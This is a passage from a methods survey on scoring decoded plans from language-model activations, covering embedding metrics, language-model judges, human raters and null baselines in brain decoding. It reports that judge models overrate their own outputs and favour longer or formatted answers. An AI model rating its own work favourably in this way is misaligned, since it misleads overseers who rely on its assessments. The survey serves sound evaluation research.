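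The score may also depend on where in the text a match occurs. If an embedding model gives extra weight to opening tokens, a decoder that gets the first few words right and the rest wrong will score higher than it should. A plan decoder could plausibly make this kind of error, because the activation it reads feeds directly into the prediction of the next token. An experimenter can test for the bias by putting the same error in the first sentence of a paragraph, then in the last, and comparing how much the score falls. Many embedding models also ignore text beyond a maximum length, so errors past that point don't affect the score.

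### Results depend on the embedding model

These weaknesses vary so much between embedding models that a result from one model may not hold for another. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared the similarity scores of negated sentences with those of lightly changed sentences. The two sets of scores overlapped by about 2% in one favourable case, but almost completely for some other models.

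Fixed thresholds are especially unreliable. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models, includes an answer checker that by default accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to the reference is at least 0.8. In Frias's tests, the checker accepted 43% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. Anyone who counts a decoder as successful on every example above some cosine needs evidence that this threshold separates correct outputs from incorrect ones on similar texts.

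Before using an embedding score, an experimenter can build a small test set from real reference texts. Each reference needs a paraphrase that shares few of its words, a near copy with the meaning reversed, a near copy with a wrong name or number, and a different text on the same topic. An embedding model that often ranks the reversal above the paraphrase is measuring wording or topic, and the experimenter should say so when reporting its score. People who did not build the decoder should write some of the examples. One of Frias's attempted repairs, for example, was 75% accurate on the texts used to develop it but 53% accurate on texts written separately.

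### Circular scoring

Some decoders are trained to match a target in an embedding space. Scoring them in the same space partly measures how well that training worked, and it puts decoders trained in other ways at a disadvantage.

When the future text is uncertain, embedding scores can favour a vague paragraph over a specific guess. Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two paragraphs, whose vectors have a cosine of 0.6 with each other. A decoder that always predicts one of them scores 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, for an average of 0.8. A decoder that outputs a vector halfway between the two has a cosine of about 0.89 with whichever paragraph appears. A map trained to minimise squared error learns to output this kind of average. If the text written from the averaged vector has an embedding close to it, a vague paragraph on the right topic will outscore a specific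 guess that is right half the time. Changing to another embedding model may not remove this advantage, because different models tend to group texts by topic in similar ways.

Pochinkov and colleagues avoided the most direct form of circularity by training their autoencoder method to predict SONAR vectors but scoring it with BLEURT and a separate embedding model, Qwen3. The autoencoder method had a higher average cosine similarity than the empty-context method, but a language-model judge found at least moderate agreement on details in only 3% of its outputs, compared with 15% for the empty-context method. Averaging could explain this pattern, but the linear map may also have missed details that were present in the activations.

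Guo and colleagues' brain decoder is a similar case. They trained it to match vectors from the language model Bloom, partly with a loss based on cosine similarity, and also used cosine similarity to help choose the words of the final text. They scored the text with a different model, BGE-M3, but it measures the same general kind of similarity. Their BLEU-1 and word error rate results are therefore a useful separate check, despite the faults of those scores.

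Circularity can also enter after training, when an experimenter uses cosine to choose the layer, the prompt or the best of many samples. The same cosine will then overstate the decoder's quality. In an experiment on which layers hold a paragraph's topic, Pochinkov and colleagues generated 64 samples per condition and used those that best matched the reference texts. This is reasonable for comparing conditions, since each gets 64 samples, but the resulting cosines don't show what a single decoded text would score.

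To reduce the problem, the final scorer should differ in base model, training data and objective from anything used to train the decoder or select its outputs. For example, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues note that BERTScore can serve as a training loss. BLEURT would not be an independent check on a decoder trained that way, because BLEURT was trained partly on BERTScore. The experimenter should choose the scorer before seeing any results, then repeat the comparison with a second embedding model to see whether the decoders rank in the same order.

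Even an independently trained embedding model is likely to have the same general weaknesses with numbers, negation and topic. At least one of the final scores should therefore not rely on embeddings, such as the count of correct names and numbers from the previous section. If a decoder scores highest on cosine similarity but not on that count, the evidence supports a claim about the plan's topic but not about its details.

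## Language models as judges

A language model can compare a decoded text with its reference by reading both and applying written instructions about what counts as a match. It can recognise that Decoded A paraphrases the reference and that Decoded B contradicts it, which word counts and embeddings often miss. Zheng and colleagues popularised the method in 2023. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time (Soumik, 2026, *Judging the Judges*). According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), they also found that judges were biased towards answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own answers.

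Later studies have measured these biases and found others. Most of these studies used chatbot answers, essays or code, so their results show which biases to look for but not how large they would be with decoded plans.

### Three designs

In the first design, the judge reads one decoded text and its reference, then scores the match against a rubric, a written list of criteria with a description of each score. The scale is fixed, so an experimenter can report, for example, that 20% of decoded texts got the main event right.

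In the second, the judge reads the reference and two decoded texts and picks the closer one. The resulting win rate ranks decoders but doesn't measure how good either one is, since a decoder that always produces Decoded C would beat one that produces recipes.

In the third, the judge reads one decoded text and several candidate references, and picks the true one. With eight candidates, guessing is right 12.5% of the time. This measures how far the decoded text narrows down what the model wrote, but the result depends heavily on the wrong candidates. Given Decoded C, a judge could easily pick out the bridge story from seven stories about sport, but would do little better than chance if all eight stories were about bridges. A fair test therefore needs hard negatives, which are wrong candidates chosen to share the topic and wording of the right one. Decoded B would pass even some hard tests,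 because it gets the bridge, the day and the inspectors right, although it denies that the bridge closed. It would fail only if one of the candidates said the bridge had stayed open.

### A rubric for decoded plans

A short rubric for the first design could have four lines:

- Topic: 0 for a different subject, 1 for the same broad subject, 2 for the same event or specific subject.
- Entities: how many of the reference's particular people, places, objects, dates and numbers appear, under any name. 0 for none, 1 for some, 2 for nearly all. Generic mentions, such as "bridges" in general, do not count.
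- Details: 0 for no shared claim, 1 for a minor claim only, 2 for the main claim, 3 for the main claim and nearly all the others.
- Contradictions: the number of claims in the decoded text that cannot be true if the reference is true.

| Decoded text | Topic | Entities | Details | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (paraphrase) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B (contradiction) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C (on topic only) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

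Decoded A loses points for omitting Monday and the number of cables. Decoded B gets one point for details because inspectors did examine the cables. A and B both total 5 on the first three lines, so without the fourth line the contradiction would tie with the paraphrase. Pochinkov and colleagues used a rubric with separate scales for subject, entities and details but no level for contradiction.

Reporting contradictions separately is better than subtracting them from the total, because the size of the penalty is arbitrary. B ranks above C if each contradiction subtracts one point, but below C if each subtracts three.

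In some studies, the judge answers only yes or no. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a model trained to explain features, which are directions in a model's activations that tend to stand for one concept. A judge decided whether each explanation agreed with a reference explanation. For one feature, the reference was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model's explanation was "forever". Whether those agree depends on how much difference in breadth the judge's instructions allow, so a percentage of "yes" verdicts is hard to interpret without those instructions.

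### Measured biases

The order in which a judge sees two answers can change its verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three judges compare 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The verdicts were inconsistent for 25% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3-4B and 76% with Llama3-8B. Soumik gave five judges pairs of identical answers and found almost no net preference for the first. These results are compatible, because a judge can reverse many verdicts on close pairs without favouring either position overall, and identical texts are easy to call a tie.

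Repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal that a judge favors one position. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a judge compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human versions won 56% of the time when they came first and 20% when they came second, yet repeated runs in the same order agreed 83% to 87% of the time.

The order in which a rubric lists its scores can also bias a judge. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) listed the five possible scores in ten different orders, with each score appearing equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. When rating summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias. Across the judges they tested, reordering the scores changed which response ranked first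 on 15% to 41% of prompts.

Some judges favor longer answers. Soumik paired 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added no new facts. The share of verdicts for the long version minus the share for the short one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, with differences of 0.40 to 0.76. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. A plan decoder that writes through a chat model may produce such formatting when one that writes through an autoencoder does not, so an experimenter should strip it from every text before judging.

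Judges also tend to overrate their own outputs, even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether computer programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to have predicted a pass if the program was its own as if it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, right 97% of the time, so both error rates behind that ratio were probably fairly small. The effect was much weaker when judges checked simple writing instructions, where only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically significant preference. In plan decoding, the studied model writes the reference, and a copy of it may write the decoded text, as in the empty-context method. A judge from the same family could then favour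 that method over one that writes through an autoencoder.

Small changes to the instructions can also affect how strict judges are relative to one another. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, paraphrased an essay-scoring guide and checked whether a panel of judges stayed in the same order from strictest to most lenient. The rank correlation between the orders before and after paraphrasing was 0.89 for essays in Portuguese but only 0.56 for essays in English.

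Some judges give nearly everything the same score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of 300 research proposals. Its written justifications were still specific to each proposal, and when the prompt asked only for a list of defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. The model failed at turning its assessment into a number. Reading a few sensible justifications therefore doesn't show that a judge's scores are informative. Paraphrasing the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, but the spread was still at least 42% lower than with the model's previous version.

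That failure appeared when one version of a judge replaced another, and updates often change scores. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of versions on the same essays, and all five differed in strictness, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Newer judges are not reliably stricter, since Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5 in Zhang and Yang's tests. An apparent improvement in a plan decoder between two papers could come entirely from a change of judge.

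Judges may be too lenient. *OSReward* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. Most of the wrong acceptances were of incomplete tasks. Judges may make the same mistake with decoded plans, which are usually incomplete too.

### Why decoded plans are hard to judge

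Suppose a decoder produces "The report goes on to explain what went wrong and how officials responded." This sentence fits the bridge story and thousands of others. A judge that calls it consistent with the reference is correct, but the match provides almost no evidence about the activation. The usual test cases for judges, such as answers to exam questions, seldom have this problem because a vague answer to a specific question is clearly poor.

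*Building Better Activation Oracles*, which introduced a set of tests for verbalizers, reports that it was hard to get a judge to label verbalizer outputs correctly as good or bad, even with an explicit rubric. The paper also warns that judging vagueness needs careful prompts and manual checks. It gives no error rate for vague outputs, so we don't know how lenient the judge was with them.

Knowing the reference makes this worse. Once a judge has read that a bridge closed, it can interpret "a disruption" as the closure and "officials" as the inspectors, although the decoded text mentions neither a closure nor inspectors. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) shows how strongly a reference can affect a verdict. The judges used a reference text that named the correct value to decide whether an AI agent had given a software tool the right input. When the experimenters replaced that value with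 a wrong one and changed nothing else, acceptance of correct inputs fell by 15 to 57 percentage points on two sets of tests, and acceptance of wrong inputs rose by 20 to 58 points.

Judges can also go wrong by ignoring the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told judges to mark answers by whether they agreed with the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that agreed with the false reference. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drop nearly vanished when the replacement matched the judge's own answer.

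The two findings probably differ because a judge has no prior belief about the right input for an unfamiliar tool but does have beliefs about science. Both errors can occur with decoded plans. If a model is about to write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the judge should mark a decoder's output of "Sydney" as correct and "Canberra" as incorrect. The prompt should tell the judge to ignore whether either text is true, but Lee and colleagues found that detailed instructions did not solve the problem, so a study should also test the judge on a few false references.

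### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to hide information that the judge doesn't need. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story constraints, which carry no trace of an author's writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden. When labels were added, judges raised the scores of sets labelled as their own and lowered the scores of the others, whether or not the labels were true. The prompt should therefore omit the names of decoders and models. Ordinary prose can still reveal its author through style, so the judge should also belong to a different model family than the models that wrote the texts.

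The experimenter should also shuffle the pairings, so that some decoded texts appear with the wrong reference and nothing in the prompt shows which pairs are real. A judge that finds a match in most of the wrong pairs is responding to vague wording or a shared topic. Calling the two texts "Text 1" and "Text 2" may make the judge less likely to interpret one in light of the other, though this seems to be untested for decoded plans. The third design avoids this problem more thoroughly, since the judge isn't told which candidate is the reference.

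Comparing two decoded texts in both orders removes the simplest kind of order bias, but the results depend on how conflicting verdicts are handled. Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. On ordinary chatbot answers, this raised agreement with human preferences by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On pairs where one answer was clearly better but the other was superficially appealing, it lowered accuracy significantly for three of the five judges, by 6.5 to 11.1 points, because many of the discarded verdicts had been right. Averaging the two verdicts can hide order bias, because a judge that picks the first text in every close comparison will average 50–50 and appear unable to tell the texts apart. *OSCAR* (2026) recommends estimating the order effect explicitly in the statistical model instead. For rubrics, Xu and colleagues found that averaging over three random orders of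 the scores gave about two-thirds of the benefit of averaging over ten, though only strongly biased judges benefited much.

Using a fixed judge version prevents drift within a study. Pochinkov and colleagues used a dated snapshot of GPT-4o-mini, which is good practice, but a provider can withdraw a snapshot, as happened to one of Sunkavalli's judges partway through that study. An open model with saved weights avoids this problem. If the judge has to change, the experimenter should score a fixed set of examples with both versions. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five shifts, and the smallest shift took about 100. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls that first checks whether the new scores have bunched together, then whether the examples have changed order, and only then whether all the scores have moved up or down. The experimenter can correct a uniform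 shift with a formula, but has to score everything again if the order has changed, and should not use a judge whose scores have bunched together.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that asking a small Qwen3 model five times and taking the majority verdict raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it made nearly the same errors each time. Panels of models from different families were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent. Such panels are still useful against self-preference, which a majority vote of five families reduced but did not eliminate in Pombal and colleagues' tests. An experimenter should report each judge's results as well as the majority verdict, since a decoder that wins with only one family of judges has weak support.

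Forced quotation requires the judge to copy the words from each text that support every match or contradiction it reports. A program can then confirm that the quoted words appear in the texts, and the experimenter can reject matches that rest on words like "officials". The evidence for forced quotation is indirect. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes judges that looked for faults in documents using a written record that sometimes omitted a fault. Judges often missed the omitted faults, but when the prompt warned that the record might be incomplete, three of the four recovered most of them, apparently by going back to the documents. They also raised more false alarms, so quotation could make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. Zhang and Yang's Mistral result gives another reason to try quotation, because a program could calculate the score from the quoted items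 and avoid the step that failed.

Scoring each line of the rubric in a separate call may help too. In Sunkavalli's study, this halved the halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay affects all its scores. Separate calls could stop Decoded B's excellent score for entities from raising its score for details. But Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time.

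All these remedies need checking with known-answer items, pairs whose correct verdict the experimenter already knows. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a set of 210 constructed answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. When an answer omitted a claim, the experimenters often inserted a different one about the same narrow topic, so that a judge couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic. An earlier, easier version couldn't be used to compare judges because they scored almost perfectly on it. For plan decoding, the items could include the paraphrases, reversals, wrong names and same-topic texts suggested earlier for testing embeddings, as well as vague statements that fit nearly any reference. These items test only the cases their writer thought of, so human ratings of real decoder output are still needed.

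Known-answer items also show how far to trust a reported match rate. If a judge accepts a fraction s of true matches and a fraction f of false ones, and accepts a fraction o of all decoded texts, the true match rate t is:

t = (o − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true matches and 9% of false ones. If it accepts 15% of a decoder's outputs, the true match rate is (0.15 − 0.09) / (0.90 − 0.09), or about 7%, and more than half of the accepted outputs are mistakes. A 9% false-positive rate is realistic. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that rate for gpt-oss-20b on a related task, judging whether a model's written reasoning admitted that a hint had influenced its answer. Only 36% of that judge's positive verdicts were right, although its overall accuracy was 80%. GPT-4o's false-positive rate on the same examples was 1%. Correcting the match rate this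 way works only if the examples with known answers, used to measure the judge's error rates, are about as hard as the decoder's real outputs. If the real outputs are vaguer, the correction will understate the share of accepted outputs that are mistakes.

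## Human ratings

Researchers check word counts, embeddings and language-model judges by comparing them with human ratings. For decoded plans, these ratings need care, because people disagree about what counts as a match and their answers depend on the task they are given.

### What to ask the raters

The simplest task for raters is to read both texts and give a score. Translation researchers have the most experience with this, largely through WMT, an annual conference that runs competitions for translation systems and for the scores that evaluate them. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a slider from 0 to 100, where 0 means "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". These labels would need rewriting for decoded plans. For example, Decoded A omits the day and the number of cables, which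 makes it a flawed translation but quite a good plan. Raters should also score topic, entities, details and contradictions separately, as in the judge's rubric.

In pairwise preference, raters choose which of two decoded texts is closer to the reference. This can detect small differences between decoders but, as with judges, it only ranks them. *Contrastive ESA* is a compromise in which raters see several translations of the same text together but still score each one. Garland and Berger (2026) report in *Pterodactyl* that WMT first used this method in 2026.

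In error marking, raters highlight the wrong words and label each error by severity. WMT (2026) defines a minor error as one that leaves the core message intact and a major error as one that confuses or misrepresents the meaning. Its score starts at 100 and drops by 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. Error marking takes considerable work. According to *In the Blind* (2026), 383 people marked 561,481 errors in the 2026 competition.

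Error marking works well for locating confabulations but is awkward for incomplete plans. Decoded B has two major errors, "stayed open" and "no cracks", so it would score 80 under WMT's formula. Decoded A leaves things out, and raters can't highlight missing words, so WMT records omissions separately. Decoded C is either flawless or entirely wrong, depending on whether raters treat extra content as an error.

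Raters can also try to pick the true reference from several candidates, as in the third design for judges. The wrong candidates should again be hard negatives.

In the last design, someone who hasn't seen the decoded texts writes comprehension questions about the reference, and raters answer them from the decoded text alone, with "can't tell" as an option. Four questions would be enough for the bridge story: whether the bridge was open or closed, whether inspectors found damage, how many cables were damaged, and which day it happened.

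| Decoded text | Right | Wrong | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (paraphrase) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B (contradiction) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C (on topic only) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

This design suits a plan that gives the gist but not the wording, because the answers don't depend on shared words and the results distinguish missing information from false information. The questions should be open-ended, since a list of possible answers reveals part of the text. They should focus on the main claims, or a decoder that gets the gist right will score poorly for missing minor details. A second group should answer the same questions after reading only the prefix, to show how many answers people could have guessed.

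### Agreement between raters

If two raters often disagree about the same text, at least one of them is making mistakes or they understand the task differently. The percentage of texts on which they agree is a poor measure of this, because raters who call nearly everything a failure will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if each rater gave the same proportion of each verdict but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

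Suppose two raters judge the same 100 decoded texts. Both say "match" for 12 texts and "no match" for 72, and they disagree about the other 16, so they agree 84% of the time. Each said "match" for 20 texts, so chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50, which is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Of the 20 texts that one rater called a match, the other also called only 12 a match.

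Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two raters, missing ratings and numerical scales:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same text, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the set. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference. If one rater gives Decoded A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0 for details and another gives them 2, 0 and 0, then D_o is (0 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.33. The six scores form 15 pairs with an average squared difference of 1.93, so alpha is 1 − 0.33 / 1.93 = 0.83. Three texts are far too few for a reliable estimate. Unlike a correlation, alpha falls if one rater is consistently harsher than the other.

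Low agreement between raters limits how well any automatic score can appear to perform. If two equally reliable raters make independent errors and their scores have a correlation of r, even a perfect automatic score would have an expected correlation of only √r with one rater's scores. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a study of translations tailored to their readers, reports a typical correlation of 0.48 between raters who mark errors and then use the 0–100 slider. The limit would then be √0.48, or 0.69, so a metric that has a correlation of 0.6 with one rater's scores may be better than it seems. Averaging the scores of four such raters would raise the limit to about 0.89.

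These limits also complicate claims that a judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. In the same study, ratings by Gemini 3 Flash correlated with human ratings at 0.73 or higher in all five languages tested, above both 0.48 and 0.69. The most likely explanation is that these human ratings were more consistent than usual or that the translations varied more in quality, so the comparison with 0.48 doesn't show that Gemini is better than a human rater. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between models and people was indistinguishable from agreement between people on some tasks. But it also found that agreement was low and varied with the task, language and type of text, and matching a low standard of agreement is weak evidence that a judge is accurate.

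Agreement between human raters varied widely by language in the WMT results for 2025. Lavie and colleagues checked whether a second human rater, or an automatic score, could identify the translations that the first rater had scored below 10 out of 100. In Serbian, where some systems had used the wrong script, the second rater's F1 was 86% and the best automatic score's was 74%. In Russian, the figures were 13% and 16%. Because the human raters agreed so little, the Russian ratings can't show which automatic scores are good at finding terrible translations. Raters of decoded plans may likewise agree often about topics and much less about whether the details match.

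### Testing automatic scores against people

Researchers commonly test an automatic score in two ways. In the system-level test, they average each system's results over many texts and check whether the score ranks the systems as people do. In the segment-level test, they check whether the score ranks individual outputs correctly.

A score can pass the first test and fail the second because averaging reduces random errors. Suppose one decoder's texts are always 5 points better than another's, but the score's error in comparing two texts has a standard deviation of 30 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the better text will get the higher score only about 57% of the time. If the scores are averaged over 400 texts with independent errors, the better decoder will get the higher average more than 99.9% of the time. Averaging doesn't reduce consistent biases, such as a scoring method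 that favors one decoder's style.

The table gives some of Lavie and colleagues' results, averaged over 14 language pairs. The system column measures how closely the score agrees with human ratings about which of two systems is better, allowing for statistical uncertainty. The segment column compares pairs of translations of the same source. It gives the share of pairs for which the score matches the human rater's ranking, including ties.

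| Score | Uses the reference? | System | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22, trained on human ratings | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| TASER, a judge based on OpenAI's o3 | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER without the reference | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Control that reads only the translation | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |
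| Control that reads only the source | No | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 ranked systems most accurately, but on single texts it did slightly worse than a control that never saw the source or the reference. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well the older scores did at the segment level and could not fully explain it, but they note that the texts were longer and harder than in previous years. The missing reference may be part of the reason, since TASER's segment accuracy rose from 0.499 to 0.549 when it had one. Judges also often give round numbers, which may contribute by creating ties between translations that people would rank differently.

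COMET-22 did poorly on systems partly because some translation systems had probably been tuned to score well on it or on similar metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left those systems out, its result rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's barely changed. This is the circular scoring problem from the section on embeddings, here measured against human ratings.

They also estimated how large a score difference has to be to be meaningful. A difference of 0.87 BLEU points between two systems has an 80% chance of being statistically significant as a difference in BLEU. The difference has to be 3.0 points to be 80% confident that human raters would also find a significant difference in the same direction. An improvement in BLEU can therefore be statistically significant even if people wouldn't notice it.

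The 2026 competition used new human ratings. Its findings, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), describe compact open models as "competitive quality evaluators". The 2025 results for particular judges are probably out of date, but systems and single texts still need to be tested separately.

### How much of this applies to decoded plans

The ranking of scores in the table probably doesn't carry over to decoded plans. Even in translation, BLEU can give a good version a very low score when its wording differs from the reference. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), which examined translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, reports three translations with near-perfect human scores and BLEU scores of only 9% to 18%. Good decoded plans are likely to be more like these three, with wording that differs from the reference. Judges may do better on plans than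 the table suggests, because they always have the reference.

System-level results are of limited use for plan decoding. WMT had around 20 translation systems per language pair, which gives about 190 pairs of systems to compare. A study of three plan decoders has only three pairs, and a score that ranked the decoders at random would get all three right one time in six. Plan decoding studies therefore have to validate their scores mainly on single texts. A monitor that acts on individual decoded texts also needs scores that are accurate at that level.

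According to the Galen study, a metric's correlation with human ratings depends heavily on how much the translations vary in quality. If half of a validation set consists of close paraphrases and the other half of unrelated texts, almost any metric will correlate well with the ratings. Experimenters should therefore validate on real decoder output, which is harder to rank, and report the spread of human ratings alongside the correlation.

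Cut-offs chosen in one study work badly in another because raters' use of a scale can shift between studies. Garland and Berger therefore looked for a judge whose agreement with people stayed fairly constant over a range of cut-offs, even if another judge did slightly better at one of them. An experimenter who has to turn scores into "match" and "no match" should do the same.

Some of WMT's procedures are worth copying. In most languages, two people rate each translation, and every rater also scores a shared set to identify unreliable raters. WMT also saves effort by collecting ratings only for the half of the source texts whose translations differ most. Selecting texts this way is sensible for comparing decoders, but the average rating would no longer represent a decoder's ordinary output.

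### Human ratings in decoding research

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used human ratings to check an automatic grader of their verbalizer's descriptions. The grader judged whether a description mentioned that the model was being evaluated. The hard part was telling direct references to a test from descriptions of a task's format or subject. Two of the authors graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their verdicts agreed with the grader's 97% of the time. This supports using the grader to detect mentions of evaluation, but it is not evidence about matching plans to text the model wrote later.

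Even for that purpose, the meaning of 97% agreement depends on how common such mentions were. If half of the descriptions contained one, kappa would be about 0.94. If only 5% did, chance agreement would be about 90%, and kappa would be about 0.68.

A human comparison in brain-to-text research is much closer to plan matching. In *BrainLLM*, Ye, Ai and colleagues (2023) gave the language model Llama-2 the beginning of a text and a representation of a person's brain scan, and used it to predict the words the person was hearing or reading. In one example, the prompt was "Shorter jackets are on" and the true continuation was "the cutting edge of wedding fashion for men". BrainLLM produced "the cutting edge of fashion, but they're not for everyone". A control version, which received mismatched brain scans, produced "their way out of style".

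Ye and colleagues recruited 202 online workers to compare 3,000 pairs of outputs from the two versions and choose the one closer in meaning to the true continuation. The workers preferred BrainLLM 48.4% of the time and the control 39.2%, and found the pair hard to distinguish in the other 12.4%. When they did state a preference, they chose BrainLLM about 55% of the time. The difference was statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.039). A gap of that size across 3,000 independent judgements would have given a far smaller p-value, so the test probably compared averages for the eight people whose scans supplied the data.

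The brain scans therefore improved the text enough for people to notice, but not by a large amount. The workers only chose between two outputs, so their answers don't show how often BrainLLM's text conveyed what the person had heard. Comprehension questions about the same outputs would have measured how much of the meaning the text conveyed.

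## Null baselines in brain-to-text decoding

BrainLLM's control version did fairly well with the wrong brain scans because a language model wrote its text, continuing from the true preceding words. A language model produces fluent, plausible sentences whatever the scan contains, and they usually share some words and meaning with the reference. Plan decoders that write through a language model have the same problem.

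Brain-to-text researchers report a null baseline, which is the score the same pipeline gets when they remove the brain signal, randomise it or swap it for another one. Each of these changes gives a different baseline, and a decoder can beat one without beating another.

### How a recording steers the text

Many recent decoders of continuous speech follow a procedure that Tang, LeBel, Jain and Huth published in 2023 in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*. They used fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen. The signal from one moment of brain activity takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so each image reflects many words, and there are far more words to recover than images. Tang and colleagues let a language model guess the words and used the scans to choose between its guesses:

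1. A word-rate model estimates from the scans how many words the person heard between one image and the next.
2. A language model proposes likely next words for each partial text that the decoder is keeping.
3. A linear model, fitted to earlier scans of the same person, scores how well each extended text fits the recorded brain activity.
4. The decoder keeps the best-scoring texts, known as the beam, and returns to step 2 until the recording ends.

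Later studies changed the parts but kept this design. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used a neural network in step 3 and built up Chinese text one character at a time. All these decoders use the recording only to select from what the language model proposes, so the output is fluent even if the recording contains no usable information.

### What each null removes

The simplest null is text that a language model writes without brain data. Zhang and colleagues generated ten such texts, each from ten opening characters, and averaged their scores. The average shows how well fluent text in roughly the right style scores, partly by matching common words. But this null also removes the search and everything the decoder learned in training, so a gain over it could come from the brain data, the search or the training.

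A baseline that matches the decoder more closely runs the same search but replaces the brain-based scores in step 3 with random numbers. The language model, vocabulary and text length stay the same, and only the choice between candidates becomes random. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Continuous Language from MEG Signals*, decoded magnetic recordings of people listening to Sherlock Holmes stories and generated 500 null texts this way for each trial. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, generated 200 for each test text. Zhang and colleagues did the same and used the null texts for significance tests.

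The null's other settings should match the decoder's too. The 2026 null kept as many partial texts at each step as its decoder did, but the null in the Chinese study kept 10 while its decoder kept 200. This mismatch probably makes little difference when the scores are random, but it is easy to avoid.

A null baseline that uses random scores still doesn't account for biases in the trained scorer. If the scorer tended to favour common words whatever the recording, it would match more of the reference than random choice does, and the decoder would beat the null without using the recording.

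In their 2025 study, Guo and colleagues replaced the vectors computed from brain data with random ones. The search then steers towards an arbitrary meaning. Random vectors may be very different from those a trained decoder produces from a useless recording, so the null texts may be unusually poor and the null too easy to beat. The same group's 2026 study used random scores instead.

Another option is to feed noise into the trained decoder, so that the null scores still reflect the scorer's biases. But the noise may be unlike anything in the decoder's training data, and the decoder may do badly for that reason alone. Training a second copy of the decoder on noise from the start avoids this problem. The second copy can learn the style and stock phrases of the training texts, but nothing from the recordings. If the noise is as long as the real recording, both copies can also use the length.

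The last option is to pair each text with a real recording from the wrong moment, as Ye and colleagues did for BrainLLM, so that the decoder still receives realistic inputs. This was a stricter test than removing the brain data, because BrainLLM with shuffled scans did significantly better than its underlying language model, Llama-2, given only the preceding text.

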